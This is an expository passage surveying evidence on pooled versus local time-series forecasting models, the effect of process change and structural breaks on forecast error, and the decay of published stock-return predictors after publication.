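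Simple local models did better in early competitions. NN3, held in the mid-2000s, was designed to showcase neural networks and similar methods, but Thielbar and Dickey (2011) report in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* that standard methods such as ARIMA did better than autoregressive networks. Their simulations suggest that one reason was the difficulty of fitting the networks. They generated series of 1,000 values from a network with one lag and one hidden unit, then fitted the same kind of network to them. Fitting often failed to converge, even when it started from the true weights.

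In 2018 Spyros Makridakis and two colleagues compared statistical and machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. The statistical methods were more accurate at every horizon. But the researchers trained each machine-learning model on only one series, so the comparison did not test whether training on many series improves forecasts.

The M4 competition, also in 2018, had 100,000 series from many fields. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a hybrid method. It used exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives older ones less weight, to track the level and seasonality of each series separately. A recurrent network with weights shared across many series forecast the rest. The hybrid's MASE was 1.54, against 1.66 for the benchmark, an average of three exponential smoothing methods. This was strong evidence that shared weights can help, although the hybrid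 also kept parameters for each series.

In M5, held in 2020, the task was to forecast Walmart's sales of about 3,000 products in ten stores. The winner used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Its error on the competition's scaled squared-error measure was 0.520, compared with 0.671 for the best benchmark, an exponential smoothing method. The winner averaged models fitted separately to each store, each product category within a store, and each department within a store, so no single model was trained on all the series. The entrants also had prices and a calendar of events, so the result does not measure the effect of pooling alone.

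Montero-Manso and Hyndman came closer to isolating that effect by fitting simple models to pooled series. On the 617 monthly series of the first M competition, a single autoregression with 25 lags was more accurate than automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the Theta method, another simple statistical forecaster. It used 25 coefficients for all the series, while automatic ARIMA used about 1,600. On the 23,000 yearly series of M4, a pooled model with 12 lags and their squares had a MASE of 3.01, which would have placed second in the competition. The pooled models fitted the training data worse than separate models for each series but lost less accuracy on new data, as the theory predicts.

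Ten pooled linear models, each fitted to a random group of the monthly M4 series, forecast better than one pooled model fitted to all the series, and better than the local methods. The series in a random group are no more alike than those in the whole collection, so the gain over the single pooled model must have come from the extra flexibility of fitting ten models.

These tests compare test errors at every number of lags, but a forecaster would have to choose the number in advance. Pooling also did less well on two collections. The pooled linear model beat only two of the three local methods on the 72 monthly series of the CIF 2016 competition (24 real banking series and 48 artificial ones) and on 107 American macroeconomic indicators.

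The most useful test for the dispute about mixed domains used all 100,000 M4 series together, from hourly to yearly data, with a window of only 12 values. The errors are for forecasts one step ahead.

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA, one model per series | 0.762 |
| Pooled linear model | 0.928 |
| Pooled network | 0.815 |
| One network per data frequency | 0.763 |
| Pooled network with descriptive features | 0.760 |

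Pooling all the series without further information was clearly worse than fitting local models. The network matched the local models when its inputs included the frequency of the data and summary features of each series. This supports Dai and colleagues' objection to pooling unrelated fields without identifying them, but it shows that a modest amount of identifying information can remove most of the harm.

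### Pooling under controlled conditions

Simulated series let researchers vary one condition at a time. In *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020) generated collections of 100 series from autoregressions with three lags, using either the same process for every series or a separate process for each. They forecast three steps ahead and repeated each test on many simulated collections.

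| Collection | Pooled linear | Local AR, 3 lags | Pooled recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process, 18 values each | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| One process, 180 values each | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 100 processes, 180 values each | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The scores are MASE. As in the worked example, pooling helped when the series were short, made no difference when they were alike and long enough, and hurt when they were long and different. In the mixed collection, pooling hurt the network less than the linear model, because the network could adapt its forecast to the window.

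Local models were not always more accurate on mixed collections, however. In another test, each series switched between autoregressions according to its own past values, and the coefficients varied from series to series. With 240 values per series, a local model of the right form scored 0.51, while a pooled recurrent network and pooled gradient-boosted trees both scored 0.45. The local model had too little data to estimate its coefficients. In a third test, on a mixture of four processes, labelling each series with its process lowered the network's MASE from 0.87 to 0.84. The rules of all these processes stayed fixed, so the study does not test whether pooling helps when the rules change.

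Researchers can also pool many series to learn which model to use, while still estimating its coefficients separately for each series. *MetaARIMA* (Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares, 2026) recorded how up to 400 ARIMA specifications performed on each of 95,000 M4 series, and trained a model to predict from a series' features which specifications would do well. For a new series, the model proposes 25 candidates, and a local procedure picks one and estimates its coefficients from that series alone. Trained only on M4, the method beat automatic ARIMA on seven of nine other datasets. Pooling reduced the number of candidates each local fit had to choose from, which is the number that enters the overfitting bound.

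### Estimating the process from the input window

After training, a pooled network has the same weights for every series, so everything specific to one series has to come from its window. For an AR(1) around zero, the window gives a simple estimate of the coefficient:

$$\hat{\phi}=\frac{\sum_t x_t x_{t-1}}{\sum_t x_{t-1}^2}$$

*Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) restates the classical result that, for a stationary series, least-squares estimates of this kind approach the true coefficients as the window grows. A sufficiently flexible network can approximate this calculation and multiply the estimate by the last value. No one has to program the calculation, because training favors any computation that lowers the average error over a mixed collection of series.

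Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, separate two tasks within a pooled forecast. One is to work out which process generated the window, and the other is to forecast given that process. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error combines them:

$$\hat{x}_{t}=\sum_k P(\text{process }k\mid\text{window})\times E[x_{t}\mid\text{window},\text{process }k]$$

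With continuously varying coefficients, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose half the series in a pool have a coefficient of 0.9 and half have 0.1, all with normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. If the network's only input is the last value, 1.6, the two processes are almost equally likely. Their forecasts would be 1.44 and 0.16, and the best combined forecast is about 0.86. If the input is instead the window 2.0, 1.9, 1.5, 1.6, the values are close enough together to be far more likely under the coefficient of 0.9, whose probability rises to about 98%. The combined forecast becomes 1.42, almost what a local model with the correct coefficient would predict. The three older values help to identify the process, although they have no direct effect on the next value.

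Butera and colleagues prove that if the next value depends on the last $P$ values, and those values do not fully identify the process, a pooled model needs a window longer than $P$ to reach the lowest possible error. They tested this on 1,000 artificial series whose next value depended on the last two. Local networks came close to the lowest possible error with a window of two, while a pooled network needed a much longer one. The pooled network also came close when given a two-value window plus a separate stretch of 46 older values from the same series, even though that stretch was not adjacent to the values being forecast.

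They ran a similar test on two pretrained forecasters, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, using traffic, energy and climate data. The models received the latest 24 values and a block of values from two weeks earlier. On most datasets, lengthening the old block improved forecasts much as lengthening an ordinary window did. This suggests that part of the benefit of a long window comes from helping the model identify the process that generates the data, rather than from patterns that span the whole window.

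Training on a mix of domains makes identification harder, but a longer window can often compensate. In another simulation, Butera and colleagues trained networks either on one family of processes or on several together. At the same window length, the mixed networks forecast each family less accurately, but with longer windows they matched or beat the specialised networks. On real data, the pretrained forecasters needed much longer windows than a network trained on the target dataset alone.

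Longer windows help less when the signal is weak, because even 96 values cannot reliably identify a coefficient as small as 0.07. The analysis also assumes that each series follows one process throughout. After a conditional shift, older values in the window come from the old process, so a longer window can make the forecast worse. Butera and colleagues leave rapidly changing processes to future work.

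### Training on simulated series alone

A network that can identify a process from its input window might not need real training data. Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, using seasonal ARIMA processes, which include terms for the same point in earlier seasons. They drew the coefficients at random, within limits that keep the series from exploding, and generated new series throughout training. The network was N-BEATS, which is made of fully connected layers. After training, they froze its weights and tested it on real series.

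The baseline is AutoARIMA, which chooses and fits a seasonal ARIMA model for each test series. GIFT-Eval is a benchmark of 23 datasets from seven fields. Each method's score on it is its MASE divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The M-series combine the M1, M3 and M4 competitions with a tourism competition, and their scores are ordinary MASE.

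| Method | GIFT-Eval | M-series |
|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA, fitted to each test series | 1.074 | 0.843 |
| N-BEATS, trained on simulated seasonal ARIMA series | 0.940 | 0.891 |
| N-BEATS, trained on the full simulator | 0.849 | 0.869 |

The full simulator also combines two seasonal patterns and adds irregular noise. On GIFT-Eval, the network trained on plain seasonal ARIMA series beat AutoARIMA by about 12%, although all its training examples came from the family of models that AutoARIMA fits. On the M-series, AutoARIMA was better by about 5%.

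The GIFT-Eval result reflects AutoARIMA's weaknesses as much as the network's strengths. AutoARIMA's score of 1.074 is worse than the seasonal naive forecast's. AutoARIMA did particularly badly at horizons of 720 steps or more, where it scored 1.615, against 0.923 for the network trained on the full simulator. The gap was smaller at short horizons, where AutoARIMA scored 0.935 and the network scored 0.802.

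Oreshkin and colleagues leave open why a network can beat the method that inspired its training data. The formula from Butera and colleagues suggests one explanation. AutoARIMA picks one specification, estimates its coefficients and forecasts as if both were correct. Training pushes the network towards an average over all the processes that could have produced the window, which is safer when the data do not clearly favour one of them. This would also explain a smaller benefit on more regular series, where the process is easier to identify.

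In this experiment, the network could not have learned from real series that resembled the test data, so it must have relied on what it could infer from each window. Pooling can therefore teach a general forecasting method as well as patterns that the series share. But that method depends on the kinds of series in the training data. When Oreshkin and colleagues looked for real monthly M4 series that their simulator did not cover, the most unusual ones typically had abrupt level shifts, structural breaks or isolated spikes.

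## The case that the assumption of a fixed process is at fault

Supporters and critics of pooling mostly take for granted that the rule behind the training data will also govern the future. Let $L_\tau(f)$ be the expected squared error of a forecasting function $f$ on date $\tau$. Training on the last $k$ dates looks for the function with the lowest average past error,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\tau=t-k}^{t-1}L_\tau(f)$$

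but the forecaster wants a low $L_t(f)$, the error on the date still to come. If the next value depends on the past in the same way on every date, a function that captures this dependence minimises both. If the dependence has changed, more data and better optimisation only bring the model closer to a rule that no longer holds. A change within the training period makes the data look inconsistent, as RBC Borealis points out, while a change afterwards leaves the model with a rule that was once right.

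ARIMA also assumes fixed coefficients, so this assumption alone cannot explain why networks forecast less accurately than ARIMA does. For the argument to hold, the same mistake must increase a flexible model's error more.

### Why small models may suffer less

A model with few coefficients needs little data. Least squares with $p$ coefficients and $n$ observations adds roughly $p/n$ of the noise variance to the expected squared error. An autoregression with three weights and a constant adds about 8% when its training window has 50 values. A linear model with 96 weights needs about 1,200 values to keep the added error at 8%. In daily market data, that is nearly five years instead of ten weeks. The small model can therefore drop most of the data from before a change.

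Forecasters also refit small models more often than large networks. But they have to shorten the training window themselves, because automatic ARIMA fits the whole series by default.

Differencing helps without any refitting because it lets a forecast follow the latest level. Economists studied this kind of protection long before anyone forecast with large networks.

### Shifts in level

Clements and Hendry (1996) objected to forecasting theory that assumes a constant process, because this assumption rules out the structural changes behind some of the worst forecast failures. They compared two kinds of model for several related economic series. An equilibrium-correction model pulls its forecasts back towards an estimated long-run relationship, such as the one between consumption and income. A differenced model predicts only changes, so it has no level to return to. They showed that the differenced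 model is more accurate in some conditions, even though it ignores the long-run relationship.

An AR(1) with a mean is the simplest equilibrium-correction model. In the earlier example with a coefficient of 0.8, if the mean moves from 100 to 110 and there are no shocks, the series goes from 100 to 102, 103.6 and 104.9. At 103.6, a model that still uses the old mean forecasts a fall to 102.9. *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) describes it as typical for forecasts to move in the opposite direction to the data after the equilibrium shifts.

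One remedy, intercept correction, adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the example, the outdated model is always 2 too low on average, and the correction removes this bias. But the latest error also contains the latest shock, so the correction doubles the noise variance. It helps only if the squared bias is larger than the noise variance. Another remedy, differencing twice, amounts to forecasting that the latest change will repeat. If a series that grew by 0.5 a month starts to grow by 2, a model with the old growth rate is 1.5 too low every month, while the twice-differenced forecast adjusts after one month. Hendry attributes the success of such devices to lower bias, which comes with somewhat higher variance.

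The table gives the mean squared error of one-step forecasts when the shocks have a variance of 1. In the middle column, the series has settled around its new mean of 110. In the last column, the mean is still 100 but the coefficient has changed from 0.8 to −0.2.

| Forecast | Mean moves to 110 | Coefficient moves to −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct new model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outdated AR(1) | 5.0 | 2.0 |
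| Outdated AR(1) plus its latest error | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Last value | 1.1 | 2.5 |

After the shift in level, repeating the last value is almost as good as knowing the new mean. After the conditional shift, both methods do worse than the outdated model. Rescaling each input window by its own mean likewise protects a network against shifts in level but does little against conditional shifts.

### How much of the past to use

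After a conditional shift, the forecaster has to re-estimate the model and decide how much old data to keep. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) traces this problem to work by M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann. In 2007, they showed that the best window after a structural break balances the bias from older data against the variance from using only the few newer observations. It can therefore be best to keep some data from before the break.

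For example, suppose a forecaster is estimating the mean of a series with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The mean moved by $d$ exactly $n$ dates ago, and the window includes $m$ older values. The expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\left(\frac{m\,d}{n+m}\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}$$

If a forecaster predicts with the average of a recent window, its expected squared error is lowest when values from before the break make up a share $\sigma^2/(2nd^2)$ of the window, where $n$ is the number of values since the break, $d$ is the change in the mean, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values around their mean. If the formula gives more than 1, the forecaster should keep the whole history. With 25 values since the break, the best choice is to keep everything if the mean moved by 0.1 standard deviations, about 7 older values if it moved by 0.3, and almost none if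 it moved by a full standard deviation.

In practice, the forecaster knows neither the date nor the size of the break. After 25 dates, a move of 0.3 standard deviations is only 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Once a move reaches two standard errors, the best share of older data is down to one eighth. Old data are therefore most useful after the breaks that are hardest to detect.

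### A bound with a term for change

According to Capponi and colleagues, earlier work on windows mostly assumed a linear model and a particular kind of change, such as a single break. They instead let the forecaster choose the type of model and the window together. Their theorem concerns the excess error $\mathcal{E}_t(f)$, which is how much larger the squared error of $f$ is at date $t$ than that of the best possible forecast. If a forecaster fits a model $\hat f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$ to the last $k$ periods, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

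$$\mathcal{E}_t(\hat f)\lesssim\underbrace{\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{E}_t(f)}_{\text{misspecification}}+\underbrace{\left(r+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)M^2}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{M^2\max_\tau\mathrm{TV}(P_\tau,P_t)}_{\text{change}}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $M$ is a limit on the size of the outcomes and forecasts, and $n$ is the number of observations in the window.

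The misspecification term is the excess error that would remain if the forecaster found the best model in its class. For a linear class, this is the error from missing any curvature in the true relationship. A richer class reduces this term, but the window does not affect it.

The estimation term is the error due to limited data. The quantity $r$ measures how well the near-optimal models in the class can fit pure noise. For a linear model with $d$ predictors, it is at most proportional to $d/n$. The estimation term increases with a richer class and decreases with a longer window.

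The last term accounts for change in the process. $P_\tau$ is the joint distribution of predictors and outcomes in period $\tau$. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound uses the period in the window that differs most from today, so extending the window can increase this term but not reduce it.

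The bound that Montero-Manso and Hyndman used to defend pooling lacks such a term because it assumes that new data come from the same processes. The new bound also makes simplifying assumptions, chiefly that observations from different periods are independent, which an autoregression violates by design.

Total variation can also exaggerate the harm. If the standard deviation of normally distributed noise doubles, the distance is about 0.32, even though the best forecast has not changed. Capponi and colleagues therefore prove a finer bound that replaces total variation with the average squared difference between the past and current best forecasts and a measure of change in the distribution of the predictors. Both are zero in the doubled-noise example.

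### Why the cost is unavoidable in the worst case

A better training method might be expected to remove the last term. Capponi and colleagues prove that none can do so in every case. If every past distribution in the window is within a distance $V$ of the present one, then for any method there is some environment in which the expected excess error is at least of the order of

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{E}_t(f)+\frac{1}{n}+V$$

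The proof uses two worlds with the same past. In both, a rare situation occurs with probability $p$, and until now the outcome in that situation has always been 0. Today it becomes +1 in one world and −1 in the other. Because the training data are the same, any given method makes the same forecast for that situation in both worlds, and the forecast is off by at least 1 in one of them. With $p=0.1$, the excess error in that world is at least 0.1, however large the model and however long the history.

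The theorem describes the worst case, but real changes are often gradual and sometimes resemble earlier ones. It also covers only methods that learn from past data, so it does not apply to a forecaster who has outside information about what has changed.

### A worked example of drift

Capponi and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a predictor $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an outcome

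$$y=c_t\,x+\gamma\sin(2\pi x)+\varepsilon$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 1. The slope $c_t$ moves by $\eta$ each period, and $\gamma$ is the size of a wave that a straight line cannot represent. The forecaster sees one observation per period. The choice is between a linear model and a flexible one (a kernel method, which fits smooth curves). Up to constants, their error bounds for a window of $k$ periods are

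$$\text{linear: }\gamma^2+\frac{1}{k}+k\eta\qquad\qquad\text{flexible: }\frac{1}{k^{2/3}}+k\eta$$

The flexible model has no misspecification term, but its estimation term falls more slowly as the window grows. The best window is about $\eta^{-1/2}$ periods for the linear model and about $\eta^{-3/5}$ periods for the flexible one.

With $\eta=0.0001$, this gives about 100 periods for the linear model and 250 for the flexible one. The errors are then about $\gamma^2+0.01$ and 0.025, so the linear model has the lower error when $\gamma^2$ is below 0.015, or $\gamma$ below about 0.12. A flexible model trained on 5,000 periods would have a drift term of 0.5, twenty times its lowest total error.

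The same formulas show what happens when drift is faster, or when the forecaster has 100 independent series that follow the same changing rule.

| | $\eta=0.0001$, one series | $\eta=0.001$, one series | $\eta=0.0001$, 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best window, linear | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| Best window, flexible | 250 | 63 | 40 |
| Linear wins if $\gamma$ is below | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Faster drift favours the simple model, but pooling favours the flexible one because 100 series provide as many observations in 40 periods as one series does in 4,000. This is probably the best argument for training on many series when the process changes. It holds only if the series change together and are otherwise close to independent, and shares in one market are not close to independent.

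The windows in this example are shorter than they need to be. The predictor's distribution never changes, so the drift term in the finer bound is only the squared change in the rule, roughly $(k\eta)^2$ instead of $k\eta$. With $\eta=0.0001$, the best windows are then about 460 and 1,000 periods, and the linear model does better when $\gamma$ is below about 0.09. The conclusion about simple and flexible models still holds, but slow drift is much less harmful than originally calculated.

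### The test on American industries

Capponi and colleagues tested these ideas by forecasting the daily returns of 17 portfolios of American shares, one per industry, from January 1990 to November 2016. The 129 predictors included macroeconomic factors, the previous day's industry returns, and the returns of 94 portfolios that bet on company characteristics such as size or past performance.

The first, simple comparison was between a linear model trained on the latest 64 months and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the whole history. In each of the three recessions in the sample, the linear model was more accurate for more than half of the industries. In several other years, including 1994 and 2003, a forest trained on the latest 64 months beat one trained on the whole history for at least half of the industries.

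Their main method, ATOMS, chooses a model every month. The candidates are linear models and random forests with various settings, trained on windows from one month to the whole history. To compare the candidates, the method holds back a random fifth of the trading days in each past month. For any two candidates, it computes the difference between their squared errors on the held-back days, averaged over the last $\ell$ months.

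Choosing $\ell$ is difficult because a long comparison period may be out of date and a short one is noisy. ATOMS estimates the noise from the spread of the daily differences. It also checks whether the result for $\ell$ months disagrees with the results for shorter periods by more than noise would explain, and treats any excess as evidence that conditions have changed. It then uses the $\ell$ with the lowest sum of estimated noise and excess disagreement. To avoid comparing every pair of models, it picks one at random, keeps only those that beat it, and repeats this until one remains.

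Some benchmarks chose from the same kinds of candidates but compared them over fixed periods of 32 months, 128 months or all available history. Another used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, on the latest 36 months. The last was a regime-switching model, which moves between two fixed linear rules. The table shows the out-of-sample R² averaged over the industries, measured against a forecast of zero instead of the historical average.

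| Method | 1990–2016 | June–Oct 1990 | May–Oct 2001 | Nov 2007–June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Regime-switching | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

Over the whole period, ATOMS scored 14% higher than the best fixed window. A portfolio based on its forecasts had a monthly Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) of 0.33, against 0.30 for the best fixed window.

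Capponi and colleagues emphasise the recessions, when they expect conditions to change most. But in 2001 and 2007–2009, ATOMS beat the best fixed window by only 0.002. Its only clear win was in 1990, over five months. The data begin in September 1987, so the 32-month window left out at most the first five months of the full history, which include the stock market crash of October 1987. The gap between 0.009 and −0.031 may therefore depend largely on one extreme month.

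The 32-month window also performed worst of the three fixed windows over the whole period, so relying only on recent data was a poor strategy. Capponi and colleagues suggest that long windows can help even in a crisis, because they may include earlier crises that resemble the current one more than the preceding calm months do.

There are also reasons to doubt the absolute size of the results. The researchers assign monthly predictors, including the returns of ten portfolios, to every trading day of the same month. Without a lag, forecasts early in the month could use returns from later in it. The researchers write that they lag their factors to prevent this, but an R² near 5% is very high for stock returns. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy, since a leak would affect all of them.

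The Sharpe ratios depend on a trading cost of 0.04% divided by 252 per unit traded, which is almost zero. The ATOMS portfolio trades about 12 times its own size each month, so a cost of 0.04% per unit traded would total about 5.7% of the portfolio's value a year. The test is good evidence that the best model and window vary over time, and weaker evidence that an investor could profit from this. The test did not include neural networks.

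### When the cause of the change is outside the data

Some researchers doubt that the underlying process changes as often as it seems to. *Intervention-Aware Forecasting* (Xu, Wang and Xu, 2024) describes a series as the output of a system that depends on its own past and on outside interventions $u$. In the simplest linear case, $y_{t+1}=a\,y_t+b\,u_t$. A model given only the history can at best forecast the average over all possible interventions, so its error variance is at least $b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$. Observing one of several independent interventions removes that intervention's share of the error.

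Suppose a shop runs a promotion on a random fifth of days, and each promotion adds 50 sales. The best forecast from past sales alone adds 10 every day, which is 10 too many on ordinary days and 40 too few on promotion days. These errors add 400 to the error variance, no matter how much history the model has. A model that also has the promotion calendar avoids these errors.

This result does not depend on the process changing. If the promotions are random and equally likely every day, the sales series is stationary and the missing calendar only adds noise. The series appears to change when the hidden cause persists, as when the shop runs promotions for a whole quarter and then stops. Sales alone then show two structural breaks, but one fixed rule describes the whole period once the calendar is included. Dai and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call concept drift, a change in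 the relationship a model has learned, is an unobserved intervention of this kind. They also warn that a model without this information will make confident errors because it extends the old pattern into the new conditions.

Almost any change can be attributed to some hidden cause, so this explanation is useful only if someone can identify and measure the cause and the forecaster knows its future value. For this reason, Xu and colleagues accept only three kinds of input: facts known in advance, such as holidays; forecasts from another source, such as weather reports; and hypothetical events that a user wants to explore. A surprise decision by a central bank is none of these. Adding interest rates to a model of share prices may make the rule more stable, but the forecaster then has to predict interest rates.

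A forecaster also needs past examples to learn from. In Liu and Lehrmann's social media example, a record of users' illnesses would help to explain past changes, but no record could show how people will respond to a feature that has never existed.

The benchmark *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can use information about outside causes. Its tasks come from simulators, in which the designers choose a target series and the variables that drive it. These drivers change during the history, so a model can learn their effects. The designers then generate two futures from the same history, with different driver values in each. A model that ignores the drivers must give the same forecast for both futures, as in the proof of the lower bound.

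### Weather and markets

Weather shows that a learned forecaster can work on a changing series. Temperatures vary with the seasons and the climate is warming, but the physical laws of the atmosphere stay the same. Dai and colleagues contrast such systems with economies, where predictions can affect outcomes. Learned models now lead in forecasting hurricane paths. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts.

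Learned weather models benefit from fixed laws, but also from starting with measurements of the atmosphere over a wide area, which capture many of the causes of tomorrow's weather. A model given only the past readings of one thermometer would have no information about an approaching cold front, and its errors would look like the effects of a changing process. Most models of share prices are similarly limited, since their inputs include past prices and a few other variables but not the news that will move the market.

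Better measurement would narrow this gap but not close it. Unlike storms, markets respond to forecasts, because investors trade on them, and those trades can weaken the pattern that a model has learned.

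## The case that regularities in financial data do not last

A pattern in past returns can be missing from later ones for three reasons. It may have been a chance finding. Traders may have discovered it and removed it by trading on it. Or the economy may have changed so that the cause of the pattern no longer exists. Training a forecaster on more data protects against chance findings, but it does not restore a pattern that traders have removed.

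### How trading on a forecast removes it

Under the efficient market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in 1970, competition among traders makes prices reflect everything known about an asset's future value. According to Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, traders who see a signal that the price does not yet reflect will buy, raising the price until it does.

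Suppose investors normally expect a share to return 1% a month as compensation for its risk. The price is 100, and a signal implies an expected price of 102 in a month. Anyone who buys at 100 expects 2%, so buyers bid the price up to about 100.99 (102/1.01), where the expected return is 1% again. The expected price in a month is still 102, but about half of the rise now happens as soon as the signal appears, and anyone who reacts later misses that half.

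Trading costs keep traders from removing the whole pattern. If buying and selling the share costs 0.3%, traders stop at about 100.69, where the extra return just covers the cost. A weaker version of the hypothesis allows for this because it requires only that nobody can profit from the remaining information after costs.

A model trained on the earlier data has learned that the signal adds 1 percentage point to next month's return, but the signal now adds only 0.3. The forecasters caused this conditional shift. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, conclude that stable patterns will "self-destruct" once many investors find them, and that this makes returns non-stationary.

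Timmermann (2008), in *Elusive Return Predictability*, describes a life cycle in which a forecasting method works while few people know it, attracts money as its track record grows, and stops working when prices reflect its forecasts. The cycle is slower for a weak signal because investors take longer to notice it. Lo (2004), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, treats this competition as evolutionary, with investors who follow simple rules of thumb and adapt as conditions change. In this view, markets are efficient to varying degrees, and a pattern can return if the traders who exploited it lose money and leave.

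### Why single patterns settle little

The link between oil prices and share returns plausibly changed because the economy did. Some studies found that oil prices predicted share returns around the price shocks of 1973 and 1974. Timmermann points out that investors could hardly have known this earlier, because oil prices had moved much less freely until then, and that the relationship faded in later decades.

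Other cases are harder to classify. One well-known study found that simple trading rules based on past prices had earned high returns, but the rules stopped working in the years after its publication. Traders may have copied them, or the researchers may have picked rules that had worked by chance. The history of a single pattern fits both explanations, so researchers need many patterns discovered at different times to tell which explanation is right.

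### Ninety-seven predictors before and after publication

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) covers 97 predictors from 80 published studies. These are features of companies, such as size or recent share performance, that researchers had used to predict which shares would do better. For each predictor, McLean and Pontiff formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They compared its return in three periods: the original study's sample (323 months on average), the gap between the end of that sample and publication (56 months), and the time after publication (156 months).

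Returns due to luck in the original sample should disappear as soon as new data arrive, whether or not anyone has read the study. Trading by readers should mostly begin with publication. The table gives the change in monthly return, in percentage points, expected under each explanation alone for a predictor with the average original return of 0.582%.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
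| The original return was all luck | −0.582 | −0.582 |
| Readers traded all of it away | 0 | −0.582 |
| It was real, and readers did not trade on it | 0 | 0 |
| Measured change | −0.150 | −0.337 |

The measured falls of 26% and 58% come from a regression that gives each predictor its own baseline. The plain averages for the three periods are 0.582%, 0.402% and 0.264%, which imply falls of 31% and 55% from the first period.

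McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck, because some traders probably learn of a result before it appears in a journal. The remaining 32 points are then a lower limit on the effect of publication. Trading evidence supports this reading, since after publication volume rose in the shares concerned, and so did bets against the shares the predictor ranked lowest. Returns after publication were also lower for predictors that rely on shares that are cheap to trade.

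A general change in the economy or in trading costs could also lower returns over time. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared published predictors with not-yet-published ones in the same month. Returns were still 53% lower after publication. The comparison controls for changes that affect all predictors equally, but not for a change that happens to affect a particular predictor after its publication.

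These estimates are imprecise because the gap before publication is short. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put the standard error of the 26% fall at around 10 percentage points, so the share due to luck could be anywhere from nothing to nearly half. Returns were also about as high in the first year after the original samples ended as before, although any part due to luck should have disappeared immediately.

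The size of the decline matters for forecasting accuracy. Suppose a model has learned a coefficient $\beta$ that explained a share $R^2$ of the variation in returns, and the true coefficient has shrunk to $k\beta$. The outdated forecast adds $(1-k)^2\beta^2$ to the squared error, while ignoring the predictor adds $k^2\beta^2$. Measured against a forecast that ignores the predictor, the model's new score is therefore

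$$R^2_{new}=(2k-1)\,R^2$$

If coefficients shrink in line with portfolio returns, $k$ is 0.42 after publication, and an original R² of 0.5% becomes −0.08%. The model then forecasts worse than one that ignores the predictor, even though the predictor still points in the right direction and a portfolio based on it still earns money before costs. Halving the learned coefficient would raise R² to a little under 0.1%.

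### How much of the decline is due to trading

Chen and Zimmermann estimate the role of luck another way, from the strength of the published results. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and chance alone gives t-statistics a standard deviation of about 1. If the t-statistics of all the ideas researchers tried had a standard deviation of 3, noise would account for one ninth of their variance, and the best correction would shrink each estimate by about 11%. Chen and Zimmermann report that three separate studies using such methods estimate the correction at 10% to 15%. Long after the original samples, returns are down by about 50%, so Chen and Zimmermann attribute the other 35 to 40 percentage points to real changes in expected returns.

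Real changes in return patterns can have causes other than investors reading academic journals. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) mechanically generated about 29,000 accounting ratios and selected those with t-statistics above 2 in the same periods that published studies had used. After those periods, the mechanical predictors kept 51% of their original return, and about 200 published predictors kept 53%. If publication caused most of the decline, the published predictors should have lost more.

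This comparison does not rule out trading as a cause of the decline. The strongest mechanical ratios covered the same themes as the published research, such as company investment and share issues, so people trading on the published versions would have weakened both. The mechanical predictors may also have owed more to luck, since any ratio with a t-statistic above 2 qualified. They could then have lost more from luck and less from trading than the published predictors did, which would hide the effect of trading.

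The ratios that worked best from 1963 to 1980 kept their full returns, on average, from 1981 to 2004. If the original returns had been luck, they would not have lasted another 24 years. After 2004, returns were only 40% as large as in the original period. Chen and colleagues mention two explanations from earlier work, the spread of the internet and learning from academic publications, and both involve more or cheaper trading.

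Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found less support for the trading explanation. They rebuilt 72 published strategies, whose Sharpe ratios fell by an average of 43% after publication, and tried to predict which would fall most. The year of publication explained 30% of the differences between strategies, with newer ones losing more. Signs of overfitting, such as complicated formulas and results that depended on a few observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily investors could trade a strategy explained almost none of the remaining differences.

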